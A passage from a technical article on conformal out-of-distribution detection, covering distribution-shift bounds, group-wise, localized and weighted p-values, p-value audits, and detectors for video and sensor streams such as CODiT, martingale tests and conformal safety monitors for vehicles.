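If the scores are independent and every calibration score is at distance $d$ from the new one, each term is at most $2d - d^2$. For normal distributions half a standard deviation apart, $d$ is 0.197, so the bound at ε = 0.05 is 40.6%, while the actual rate is 12.6%. If all the calibration inputs come from a single distribution, a simpler argument gives a bound of ε + $d$, or 24.7%, because changing the new score's distribution changes the probability of a flag by at most $d$. Both bounds are loose because they cover every change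 of this size, including one that moves all the affected scores just past the threshold.

The bound depends on the distance between the old and new scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the images. For example, a new sensor may leave a faint noise pattern on every picture, so that the distributions of old and new images don't overlap and the distance between them is 1. If the noise doesn't affect the equivariance error, the distance between the scores is 0 and the bound on the false-detection rate still holds. However, estimating the distance between the scores requires normal images from the new sensor, and those images can be used to measure the false-detection rate directly.

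Barber and colleagues also show how to give each calibration input a fixed weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for inputs that are probably closer to the new ones. Suppose a hospital has 900 calibration scans from its old scanner and 100 from a new one, whose normal scores are half a standard deviation higher. With equal weights and ε = 0.05, the detector flags 11.2% of normal scans from the new scanner. Giving the old scans a weight of 0.1 reduces this to 7.2%. The hospital has to choose the weights without looking at the data. If the scanners turn out not to differ, the original bound still holds.

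### Correct alarms that nobody wants

The 12.6% is not strictly a false-detection rate, because images from the new camera come from a different distribution. They are OOD by definition, and the detector is right to flag them. But a user who knows that the classifier works equally well with both cameras will regard these flags as false alarms. Most users want to know whether they can trust the prediction, but the p-value only tests whether the input could have come from the calibration distribution.

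Conversely, the network's labels can become wrong without triggering an alarm. If doctors adopt a new definition of a disease, many labels may become wrong even though the scans look the same as before. The scores don't change, so the p-values look normal.

Labeling a sample of new inputs can show whether a shift is harmful. For example, a hospital could have experts label 300 random scans from the new scanner. If the classifier is right on about 90% of them, the estimate has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a harmless change from a drop to 75%. If the change is harmless, the hospital should recalibrate. Otherwise, it should keep the new scans out of the calibration set, because they would make the detector accept inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

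Another approach is to state in advance which differences don't matter. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, describe a version of outlier detection in which some features of the input may change freely. The detector should flag an input only if the rest of it is unusual given those features. If time of day is one of them, the detector should accept an increase in night-time images but still flag an image that is unusual for night-time.

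### Calibrating by group

A detector with an average false-detection rate of 5% can have very different rates for different classes. Suppose half the normal images show cats and half show dogs, and the detector flags 1% of the cats and 9% of the dogs. This can happen if both classes have normally distributed scores with the same spread and the dogs' average score is one standard deviation higher. The 5% bound holds across all the images, but someone who submits only dog photos gets false alarms on 9% of them.

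If the mix of classes changes, the bound can fail even though the images within each class look the same. With 10% cats and 90% dogs, the false-detection rate is 8.2%. This problem shows up as a change in the overall rate while the rate for each class stays constant.

The fix is to rank each input only against its own group, as Lee and colleagues do with small and large boxes. This approach, called Mondrian conformal prediction, requires exchangeability only within each group. Barber and colleagues trace it to the book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. The developer usually knows which camera or hospital a new image comes from, but not its true class.

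A developer can group images by the class that the network predicts. The bound then holds for all normal images that the network labels as dogs, some of which may be cats. A change in the mix of true classes can still invalidate the bound, because the share of mislabelled cats in that group changes.

A stricter rule computes one p-value for each class and flags an image only if all of them are below ε. A normal dog image has a "dog" p-value below ε with probability at most ε, so the rule flags it with at most that probability. The same is true for cats, so the bound holds for any mix of classes. In the example, this rule flags 5% of dogs but 0.4% of cats, so it misses more of the OOD images that score only slightly higher than typical cats.

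Split by class, the 5,000 images that Kaur and colleagues held out from CIFAR-10 would give about 500 calibration images per class. With 100 classes, each would have only about 50, and no p-value could fall below about 2%.

### Localized p-values

Some relevant features, such as brightness or a patient's age, don't divide inputs into natural groups. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, give more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new one in these features. Let $x_i$ be the features of calibration input $i$ and $s_i$ its score. A function $H$ assigns high values to pairs of similar features, and its bandwidth determines how similar they have to be. The localized p-value is

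$$p = \frac{\sum_{i} H(x_i,\tilde x)\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\} + U\,H(x_{\text{new}},\tilde x)}{\sum_i H(x_i,\tilde x) + H(x_{\text{new}},\tilde x)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose a calibration set has 900 daytime images and 100 night-time ones, and 40 of the night-time images but none of the daytime ones score at least as high as a new night-time image. The new image's ordinary p-value is 41/1001 = 0.041, so the detector flags it at ε = 0.05. If $H$ is 1 for night-time images and 0 for daytime ones, the new image is compared only with other night-time images. Its localized p-value is then about 0.40, and the detector does not flag it.

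The comparison is centred on a random point $\tilde x$ near $x_{\text{new}}$. Centring it on $x_{\text{new}}$ itself would give the new input a special role, since it would always sit in the middle of its neighbourhood. With the random centre, each input's weight matches the probability that it produced $\tilde x$, and the bound is exact for exchangeable data.

Wu and colleagues also proved that the bound nearly holds when the distribution of the features shifts, if the bandwidth is small and the shift is smooth. But a small bandwidth leaves few calibration inputs to compare with, particularly if there are many features. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the bound separately for every value of a continuous feature from finite data.

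*Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* reports that with little calibration data, tests using localized p-values can detect less than tests using ordinary ones. Its method first computes a score for how unusual each input is among its neighbours. For example, a count of rented bicycles might be normal at 8:00, when demand peaks, but strange at another hour. The method then ranks the score against the whole calibration set, which keeps the bound exact for exchangeable data and lets all the calibration inputs contribute.

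### Weighted p-values under covariate shift

If the developer knows how the features have shifted, weights can restore the bound. A covariate shift changes how often each value of some features $x$ occurs, but leaves the rest of the normal distribution unchanged given $x$. The density ratio $w(x)$ is the frequency of $x$ among new normal inputs divided by its frequency in the calibration data. The weighted p-value is

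$$p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^k w(x_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\} + w(x_{\text{new}})}{\sum_{i=1}^k w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})}.$$

If we see all $k+1$ inputs but are not told which one is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under exchangeability, whereas under covariate shift the probability is proportional to $w(x)$. The weighted p-value is the total probability of the inputs that score at least as high as the new one, so for normal inputs it falls below ε with probability at most ε.

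Suppose 800 of 1,000 calibration images are from the daytime and 200 from the night, but new images are split evenly. Daytime images get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night-time ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 5 daytime and 30 night-time images score at least as high as a new night-time image, its ordinary p-value is 36/1001 = 0.036. The weighted one is

$$\frac{5 \times 0.625 + 30 \times 2.5 + 2.5}{800 \times 0.625 + 200 \times 2.5 + 2.5} = 0.080,$$

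so at ε = 0.05 the detector no longer flags the image.

The ratio is rarely known exactly. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of both, an input to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. They also cap extreme weights. With estimated weights, the bound is only approximate and can fail even if no shift occurred, which doesn't happen with fixed weights like those Barber and colleagues use.

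Using the whole image as the feature $x$ can prevent the detector from flagging OOD images. If the new inputs include OOD images, the classifier will learn to classify those as new, which gives them large weights. An image to which it assigns a 99.5% probability of being new gets a weight of 199. If the 1,000 calibration images have an average weight of 1, the image's p-value is at least 199/1199 = 0.17, however high its score, so the detector can't flag it at ε = 0.05. The developer should therefore compute weights only from features whose variation is harmless.

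*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* points out that the calibration data must also cover every feature value that new normal inputs can have. For example, weights can correct for a higher share of night-time images only if the calibration set contains some. Likewise, if the scanner is one of the features, weights can't correct for a new scanner that produced none of the calibration scans.

Weighting makes the calibration set smaller in effect. Its effective size is

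$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

In the example above, the 1,000 images have an effective sample size of 640. If only 10 of them were taken at night, each of those 10 would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would be about 40. A new night-time image could then not have a p-value below 50/1050 = 4.8%. Randomizing the p-value, as in smoothing, removes this limit, but whether the detector flags an extreme image then depends largely on the random draw.

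Hennhöfer and Preisach measured how many detections are lost through weighting on nine tabular datasets, with a target false discovery rate of 10%. They split the data at random, so there was little real shift to correct and weighting wasn't needed. On a breast cancer dataset with 178 calibration points, the unweighted method found 28% of the anomalies on average and the weighted one found none. Randomization raised the weighted method's detection rate to 9%. On a dataset with 1,482 calibration points and easily detected anomalies, all the methods found every anomaly.

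Their own method replaces the ranks with a smooth estimate of the score distribution, and it found 35% of the anomalies in the breast cancer data. Because the estimate is accurate only for large samples, the method no longer has the exact guarantee, and its false discovery rate was slightly too high on one of the nine datasets.

For batches, Jin and Candès developed a replacement for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because weights can destroy the positive dependence that it relies on.

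*WATCH* (2025) uses weighted p-values to distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. Its scores use both the inputs and the true labels. If the p-values are still extreme after weighting for the expected shift, either the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the weights are wrong.

### Auditing the p-values

A developer can check for all these problems by collecting normal inputs from the place where the system is running and computing their p-values. If these inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set and ties are rare, every p-value is equally likely, so a histogram should be flat. The shape of any departure gives a clue to its cause:

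| Histogram of p-values | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Too many near 0 and too few near 1 | The new scores are higher, because of a new camera or because the network trained on the calibration images |
| Too few near 0 but otherwise flat | The calibration set contains OOD inputs |
| Too many near 1 and too few near 0 | The new scores are lower |
| Too many at both ends | The new inputs are more varied than the calibration set |
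| Too many in the middle | The new inputs are less varied, for example because they come from one site and the calibration set from several |
| A spike at exactly 1 | Many inputs tie for the lowest score |

With 999 calibration inputs and 1,000 new ones, each of ten equal bins should contain about 100 p-values if the two sets are exchangeable. If the scores of the new inputs are half a standard deviation higher, the lowest bin will contain about 217 and the highest about 37.

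Chance alone makes the bins uneven, and the shared calibration set adds to this, as it does in Fisher's test. The standard deviation of each count is about 13, compared with 9.5 for independent p-values. The usual chi-square test for a flat histogram assumes independence, so it would reject nearly half of all sound detectors at the 5% level. Dividing its statistic by $1 + m/k$, where $m$ is the number of fresh inputs, corrects the test, and in this example that means halving the statistic.

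The developer should also count the p-values below the chosen ε, since a histogram can look flat even when the lowest few percent are wrong. At ε = 0.05, the expected count is 50 out of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 10. The count would clearly show a rise in the false-detection rate to 12.6%, but not to 6%. Reliably detecting a rise to 6% takes about 10,000 calibration inputs and 10,000 fresh ones.

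A flat overall histogram of p-values can hide differences between groups. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, an excess of small p-values for dogs can cancel a shortage for cats. Separate histograms for each class, camera and site reveal these differences, though each needs enough data.

Running the audit on held-out data from the original source also helps identify the cause. If that histogram is uneven too, the fault is probably in the pipeline. For example, the network may have trained on the calibration images, or the pipeline may apply different transformations to calibration and new inputs. If only the fresh data give an uneven histogram, the inputs have probably changed.

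Someone has to confirm that the fresh inputs are normal without seeing their scores, because discarding inputs with suspicious scores would hide the errors the audit is meant to find. If nobody can check them all, Vejling, Pandey and colleagues (2025) describe a test in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* that can show whether the share of OOD inputs exceeds a chosen limit. They designed it for cases such as a hospital wanting to buy X-ray images from other hospitals, whose machines may differ from its own.

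One version of the test counts p-values above 0.5. If at most 5% of 1,000 fresh inputs are OOD, the count should be at least about 475. A count of 400 would be strong evidence that more than 5% are OOD. As with a single alarm, this could mean that the batch contains images the classifier can't handle, or that another hospital's scanner produces slightly different but usable images.

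## Detection in video and sensor streams

A car's camera may deliver 20 frames per second, each almost identical to the one before. Such frames are not exchangeable, because shuffling them would break the similarity between consecutive frames and so change their joint distribution.

Correlation between consecutive frames weakens the calibration set. At 20 frames per second, a thousand consecutive frames cover 50 seconds on one road in one light, so they represent normal driving far worse than single frames from a thousand drives. Correlation also makes false alarms cluster. At ε = 0.05, a detector that checks every frame raises one false alarm per second on average. A normal clip of 100 frames would have no false alarms only 0.6% of the time if the frames were independent, but 95% of the time if all 100 always shared the same p-value. Real clips fall somewhere between these extremes, and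 the per-frame bound doesn't determine where.

Some conformal guarantees hold for dependent data. *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) gives guarantees for mixing processes, in which the dependence between two observations fades as the time between them grows. Lee and Matni, in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction*, study a related method on one continuous recording. Its guarantees are comparable to those for independent data if the process is mixing and settles into a stable distribution, and they degrade gradually as the dependence grows. These conditions may suit a machine that repeats the same cycle for hours, but they suit a single drive less well because it may include no rain, night or tunnel.

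### Anomalies that no single frame shows

If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same picture of a road, every frame looks normal by itself. A skidding car may also look normal in any one frame, because a skid shows in how the view changes between frames. Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) call such cases temporal OOD data in *CODiT*. On video from a simulated frozen camera, they tested two detectors that score frames one at a time, and both performed poorly.

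CODiT applies the idea behind iDECODe to time. Its input is a window of 16 consecutive frames, and a network learns to recognize which of five changes someone has made to the window:

- double speed, which skips every second frame
- shuffle, which puts the frames in random order
- reverse, which plays them backwards
- periodic, which reverses only the second half
- none

The non-conformity score is the cross-entropy of the network's answer. As with rotations, a high error suggests that the input is OOD.

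This score is well suited to detecting a frozen camera. Sixteen identical frames look the same after any of the five changes, so the network cannot identify which one was applied, and its cross-entropy averages at least ln 5 = 1.61 over the five. A car waiting at an empty red light records almost the same video. If the normal recordings contain many such stops, their high calibration scores will make a frozen camera harder to detect, much as round washers do for rotations.

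The detector works as follows:

1. Draw one window at random from each of the $k$ calibration recordings, apply a random change to each window, and store the $k$ errors. Repeat this $n$ times to get $n$ lists.
2. For a new window, draw $n$ random changes and compute the error for each.
3. Rank the first error against the first list, the second against the second, and so on. This gives $n$ p-values.
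4. Combine the p-values by Fisher's method and flag the window if the result is below ε.

Drawing only one window per recording makes the windows within a list independent, provided that the recordings are. If $t$ is the product of the p-values, Fisher's method computes

$$t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}.$$

For independent, uniform p-values, this is the probability that their product is at most $t$. For example, p-values of 0.1 and 0.2 have a product of 0.02 and a combined value of 0.098.

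### Driving, skidding and walking

The driving experiment used video from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Kaur and colleagues trained the network on 20 recordings in clear daytime weather, calibrated it on 13 and tested it on another 27. They made the OOD recordings by adding gradually thickening fog or snow, or gradual darkness, to the 27 test recordings. With $n = 20$, the AUROCs were:

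| OOD data | Single frames, VAE | Single frames, β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.02% | 41.02% | 86.09% | 99.66% |
| Snow | 53.23% | 97.52% | 95.91% | 96.67% |
| Night | 50.86% | 95.57% | 75.07% | 98.94% |

A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a β-VAE is a variant. Optical flow measures how points move between frames. CODiT's detection rates were 98.05% for fog, 86.47% for snow and 94.55% for night. The false-detection rate was 10% according to the heading of the results table but 5% according to the text.

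The figures for the VAE are doubtful. *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) reports AUROCs of 95.54%, 99.02% and 96.42% for the same kind of detector on simulated fog, snow and darkness. Those results are for whole recordings instead of windows, which may explain part of the difference, but the gap is large enough that CODiT's lead over the VAE may depend on the baseline's setup.

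Unlike fog and darkness, which are also visible in single frames, skidding tests what is new about CODiT. The skidding experiment used real video, with 24 normal recordings for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing, plus 100 recordings of skids. With five p-values per window, the AUROC was between 84.78% and 87.67% when the network had only three changes to choose from, and 90.78% with all five. Kaur and colleagues also report that CODiT outperformed the optical-flow detector on skids and frozen cameras.

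Their last experiment used force sensors attached to people's bodies to record how they walk. Of 16 healthy people, six served for training, five for calibration and five for testing. The OOD data came from 27 patients, nine each with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), Parkinson's disease and Huntington's disease. Here the changes were filters that keep either fast or slow variations in the signal, and $n$ was 100. The baseline was a one-class support vector machine. With windows of 16 and 20 measurements, the AUROCs were:

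| Patients | Baseline, 16 | CODiT, 16 | Baseline, 20 | CODiT, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | 78.25% | 68.62% | 77.99% | 80.69% |
| Parkinson's | 74.11% | 85.38% | 74.52% | 84.40% |
| Huntington's | 76.97% | 94.17% | 76.68% | 93.74% |
| All | 76.23% | 83.85% | 76.21% | 86.68% |

The windows in this test came from only five healthy people. If each contributed the same number of windows, one person with an unusual walk could lower the AUROC by as much as 20 percentage points.

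### The p-values are not independent

CODiT's proof of the bound on the false-detection rate requires the $n$ p-values to be independent. Kaur and colleagues argue that they are, because the procedure draws the changes and the calibration windows independently each time. But all $n$ p-values are computed from the same new window. If that window is normal but confusing, such as a stop at a red light, the network will tend to make large errors under every change, and all the p-values will be small. The calibration lists also come from the same few recordings, so if those recordings are easy, every list contains low scores.

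In the extreme case, all five p-values for a window are identical. At ε = 0.05, Fisher's method then flags the window whenever the shared p-value is below 0.160. With a large calibration set, this happens for 16% of normal windows instead of 5%. The false-detection rate rises to 25% with 20 p-values, as in the driving experiment, and to 31% with 100, as in the walking experiment.

Partial dependence raises the false-detection rate almost as much. If the errors are normally distributed, and half their variance comes from the window and half from the random change, the rate at ε = 0.05 is about 13% with five p-values and 23% with 20.

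Small calibration sets add a second problem. With 13 recordings, no single p-value can be below 1/14, or 7.1%, so a detector that uses one p-value never flags anything at ε = 0.05. Yet if 20 p-values all equal 1/14, Fisher's method gives a combined value of less than one in ten million, which is far more precise than 13 recordings can support. If errors vary mainly between recordings, a new normal recording has a 1 in 14 chance of being harder than all 13, and the detector will then flag it with apparent near-certainty. In the walking experiment, with five calibration recordings, the chance is 1 in 6.

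The published measurements are more reassuring than these calculations. In the skidding experiment, Kaur and colleagues first checked the false-detection rate with one window from each of the 14 calibration recordings. The rate stayed well below ε at all ten thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5, which they attribute to the small calibration set. This is plausible because no p-value can be below 1/15, and for five independent p-values this coarseness alone would lower the rate at ε = 0.05 to about 0.5%. If the five p-values were identical, the rate would still be 13%, so their dependence was probably far from extreme.

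They then repeated the check with all overlapping windows from 34 recordings, about 862 in total, and the average rate was close to ε. A check on the driving data, with about 2,800 windows from 27 recordings, also gave an average rate close to ε. These results again suggest that the dependence was weak. It could be weak if the error depended mostly on which change the procedure drew, for example because reversed windows are much harder to recognize than sped-up ones.

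But the larger checks don't test the procedure in the theorem, which uses one window per recording. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 frames, so 862 windows from 34 recordings contain much less information than 862 separate recordings would. As with repeated scans of the same patients, the bound is least reliable at small thresholds. In other data, a stop at a red light or a person with an unusual walk could make the windows more strongly dependent.

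Dependence between the p-values puts the threshold in doubt, but it doesn't invalidate the AUROCs, which depend only on how the windows are ranked. Fisher's method ranks windows by the product of their p-values, and that ranking is useful whether or not the p-values are independent.

### Repairing the combination

CODiT could avoid this problem by drawing one window per calibration recording and adding up the $n$ errors for each window before ranking, as iDECODe does for images. The bound would then hold regardless of how the errors depend on each other. But this detector would need at least 20 calibration recordings to flag anything at ε = 0.05, more than any of the three experiments used for its main results.

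A developer can still use Fisher's method by treating its output as a score and ranking it against the outputs for other normal recordings. This also requires at least 20 recordings beyond those that produced the p-values.

Other rules combine p-values without assuming they are independent. The table shows the result of applying each rule to five p-values for one window: 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12. The last column gives the number of calibration recordings needed before each rule can flag anything at ε = 0.05 with 20 p-values.

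| Rule | Combined value | Valid under any dependence | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.0008 | No | 4 |
| Smallest p-value times $n$ (Bonferroni) | 0.10 | Yes | 400 |
| Arithmetic mean times 2 | 0.12 | Yes | 40 |
| Geometric mean times $e$ (2.718) | 0.13 | Yes | 54 |

Fisher's method would flag this window even at ε = 0.001, while the other three would not flag it at 0.05. Much of the apparent gain from using many p-values therefore depends on assuming that they are independent.

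The proof for twice the arithmetic mean shows why dependence doesn't matter. Let $f(p) = \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(1 - \frac{p}{\varepsilon}\right)$ for $p$ below ε, and 0 otherwise. For a uniform p-value, $f$ has expected value 1. The average of $f$ over all $n$ p-values therefore also has expected value 1, however the p-values depend on each other, and by Markov's inequality it reaches $1/\varepsilon$ with probability at most ε. Because $f$ is convex and nonincreasing, this average is at least $f(\varepsilon/2) = 1/\varepsilon$ whenever the mean p-value is at most ε/2. Twice the mean is therefore at most ε with probability at most ε.

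*Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024) extends CODiT from single windows to recordings of any length. (A cyber-physical system is a machine under computer control, such as a car or a medical device.) It computes a Fisher value for each overlapping window and merges these values with a rule such as Bonferroni or an arithmetic, geometric or harmonic mean. The merging step handles the dependence between windows, but within each window the method still applies Fisher's method to p-values that share one input.

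The merging rules can't correct an error already in the Fisher values. Suppose a recording has ten windows and the user wants a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole recording. Bonferroni then tests each window at 0.5%. If the five p-values within a window were identical, Fisher's method would flag 8% of normal windows at that threshold, and the rate for the recording could be far above 5%.

### Comparing frames with stored examples

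Yang and colleagues also object to Fisher's method because neighbouring frames are dependent, and they merge p-values with the harmonic mean instead. They score each frame by its distance to the most similar image in a small set of stored training images, called memories. The distance is based on the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of two images. In one experiment, they used 141 memories to represent about 2,000 training images.

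The detector compares the harmonic mean of the last few frames' p-values with a critical value ξ, slightly below ε. In the simulator, with windows of six frames and ε = 0.01, it flagged all 74 recordings with heavy rain and none of 26 normal ones. It also flagged all 27 recordings in which the car followed a bicycle. The braking system had been trained only on following cars, and in Yang and colleagues' example it misjudged the distance to the bicycle and crashed. The detector can highlight the parts of a frame that differ most from the nearest memory, in this case the pixels showing the cyclist.

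They state that the harmonic mean keeps the guarantee without independence, but it fails under some kinds of dependence. For example, if $p_1$ is uniform, and $p_2 = 2\xi - p_1$ when $p_1$ is below $2\xi$ and $p_2 = p_1$ otherwise, then $p_2$ is also uniform. Whenever $p_1$ is below $2\xi$, the arithmetic mean of the two is $\xi$, and the harmonic mean is at most that. The test therefore raises a false alarm with probability $2\xi$, almost twice ε. To keep the guarantee under any dependence, the test has to multiply the harmonic mean by a factor that grows with the number of p-values. The example is artificial, since neighbouring frames tend to have similar p-values, and for identical p-values the harmonic mean stays within the bound.

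A more practical concern is that the calibration data come from few recordings. The 1,000 calibration frames in the weather experiments came from about 20 recordings. In a test with a small robotic car that steers by laser distance measurements (LiDAR), 4,000 calibration scans came from only ten recordings, and the threshold ε was 0.001 or less. If scans differ more between recordings than within them, a normal new recording has a 1 in 11 chance of looking stranger than all ten, so a threshold of 0.001 doesn't mean that false alarms are that rare.

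### Martingale tests

Fisher's method looks at a fixed number of p-values, but a stream has no natural end. A martingale test updates its evidence after every p-value and can raise an alarm at any time. It resembles a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that small p-values will keep appearing. After $N$ p-values, the gambler has

$$M = \prod_{i=1}^{N} a\,p_i^{\,a-1},$$

where $a$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $a = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. The bet is fair because the multiplier has an average of 1 for a uniform p-value. If the p-values are independent and uniform, the gambler ever reaches $20 with probability at most 5%, however long the stream. An alarm at $M \ge 20$ therefore bounds the chance of any false alarm at all, whereas the usual conformal bound covers one input at a time. The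 p-values 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01 are enough to raise the alarm, since they turn one dollar into about $40.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents two detectors built on this test, both of which average $M$ over all values of $a$. The first uses a VAE to generate several reconstructions of each frame, computes a p-value from the error of each reconstruction, and applies the martingale to these p-values. It accumulates the results over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The second uses a network that maps training images close to a central point. It scores each frame by its distance from that point and applies the martingale to the most recent frames.

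Neither detector has the 5% guarantee. The reconstructions share one frame, just as CODiT's p-values share one window. If ten p-values are identical, a gambler with $a = 0.5$ has at least $20 whenever the shared value is below 0.137, which happens on about 14% of normal frames. Cai and Koutsoukos say that, for consecutive frames, an unrestricted martingale would keep growing even on normal data, so they limit it to a short window and assume that the frames within it are exchangeable. In one normal drive, the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE reconstructed badly, and the p-values stayed low until the sign was out of view. Their p-value formula also omits the +1, so a p-value can be zero, which makes $M$ infinite.

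The detectors did well in a simulation of emergency braking behind a stopped car, with light rain as normal and heavier rain as OOD. In its best setting, the second detector had no false alarms in 108 normal episodes and no misses in 92 OOD episodes, and took 13.29 frames on average to respond. At 20 frames per second, this is about two thirds of a second, in which a car at the initial speed of 90 to 100 km/h travels about 18 metres. But Cai and Koutsoukos chose the thresholds by searching for short delays, and they describe no separate episodes for this search. Even without that issue, no false alarms in 108 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7% per episode.

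Speed also limits how many p-values a detector can use. The VAE took 37 milliseconds per frame for 10 reconstructions and 75 for 20. A new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds, so 20 reconstructions were too slow. One pass through CODiT's network takes about 3 milliseconds, so 20 passes run one after another take about 60.

A developer can restore the martingale's guarantee by betting on recordings instead of frames. For example, a fleet operator could draw one window at random from each new drive, compute its smoothed p-value, and then add its score to the calibration set. If the drives are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniform. This test can detect changes in conditions over weeks, but it's too slow to warn a driver about a frozen camera. *WATCH*, the 2025 method for separating harmless shifts from harmful ones, also uses martingales.

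### Monitoring danger instead of novelty

An OOD input isn't necessarily dangerous. Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detectors on 105 simulated drives with lines painted on the road to mislead a self-driving system. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69.

Yang and colleagues had the same problem when they used their detector to predict crashes of the robotic car, whose LiDAR sometimes misses a wall because of reflections. In one setting, the detector predicted 91% of crashes, but 41% of its warnings were false. In a more cautious setting, it predicted 75% of crashes, and 18% of its warnings were false.

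In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on CODiT, therefore propose to predict danger directly. Their first example is a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. Changing the pole's mass made the cart's movements very unlikely under the training distribution, but the controller still kept the pole upright on average. Stronger gravity, however, tended to make the controller fail.

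Their monitor predicts where a vehicle will be over the next five time steps and computes a safety margin, for example the smallest distance to a wall minus a required 0.3 metres. It raises an alarm if the predicted margin is smaller than a buffer $C_t$, which is based on how much recent predictions overestimated the margin. Suppose the predicted margin is 0.20 metres. If 90% of recent predictions overestimated the margin by at most 0.25 metres, the buffer is 0.25 metres and the monitor raises an alarm.

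The method adjusts the buffer with adaptive conformal prediction, which doesn't assume exchangeability. It starts with a target error rate δ, such as 10%, and after each step updates the working rate $\delta_t$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the latest prediction was too optimistic by more than the buffer, and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. Errors lower $\delta_t$, which makes the buffer larger. For any sequence of inputs, the average error rate over $T$ steps differs from δ by at most

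$$\frac{\max(\delta_1,\, 1-\delta_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

This works because the vehicle's actual position soon shows whether the prediction was too optimistic. An OOD detector gets no such feedback on whether a frame was OOD.

The guarantee is informative only over long runs. With the values used in the experiments, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is about 181 divided by the number of steps, $T$. The simulated drives of the small robotic car lasted at most 200 steps, for which the bound allows an average error rate up to 90 percentage points away from the target. The bound falls to one percentage point after about 18,000 steps. The guarantee also covers only the average over time, so the errors may be concentrated in the few seconds before a crash.

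A larger buffer causes more false alarms. To limit them, the monitor saves the cases it predicted badly and trains additional prediction networks on them. Lin and colleagues report that combining the buffer with these networks caught the largest share of upcoming collisions in nearly all their tests. With five LiDAR beams missing, ordinary conformal prediction caught 56% and unadjusted predictions caught 48%.

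The monitor assumes exact knowledge of the vehicle's state, the map and the obstacles. In a real car, much of that information comes from cameras and other sensors. If a camera freezes, the monitor may keep predicting a safe path from an old image, so a detector such as CODiT is still needed to check the sensor data.
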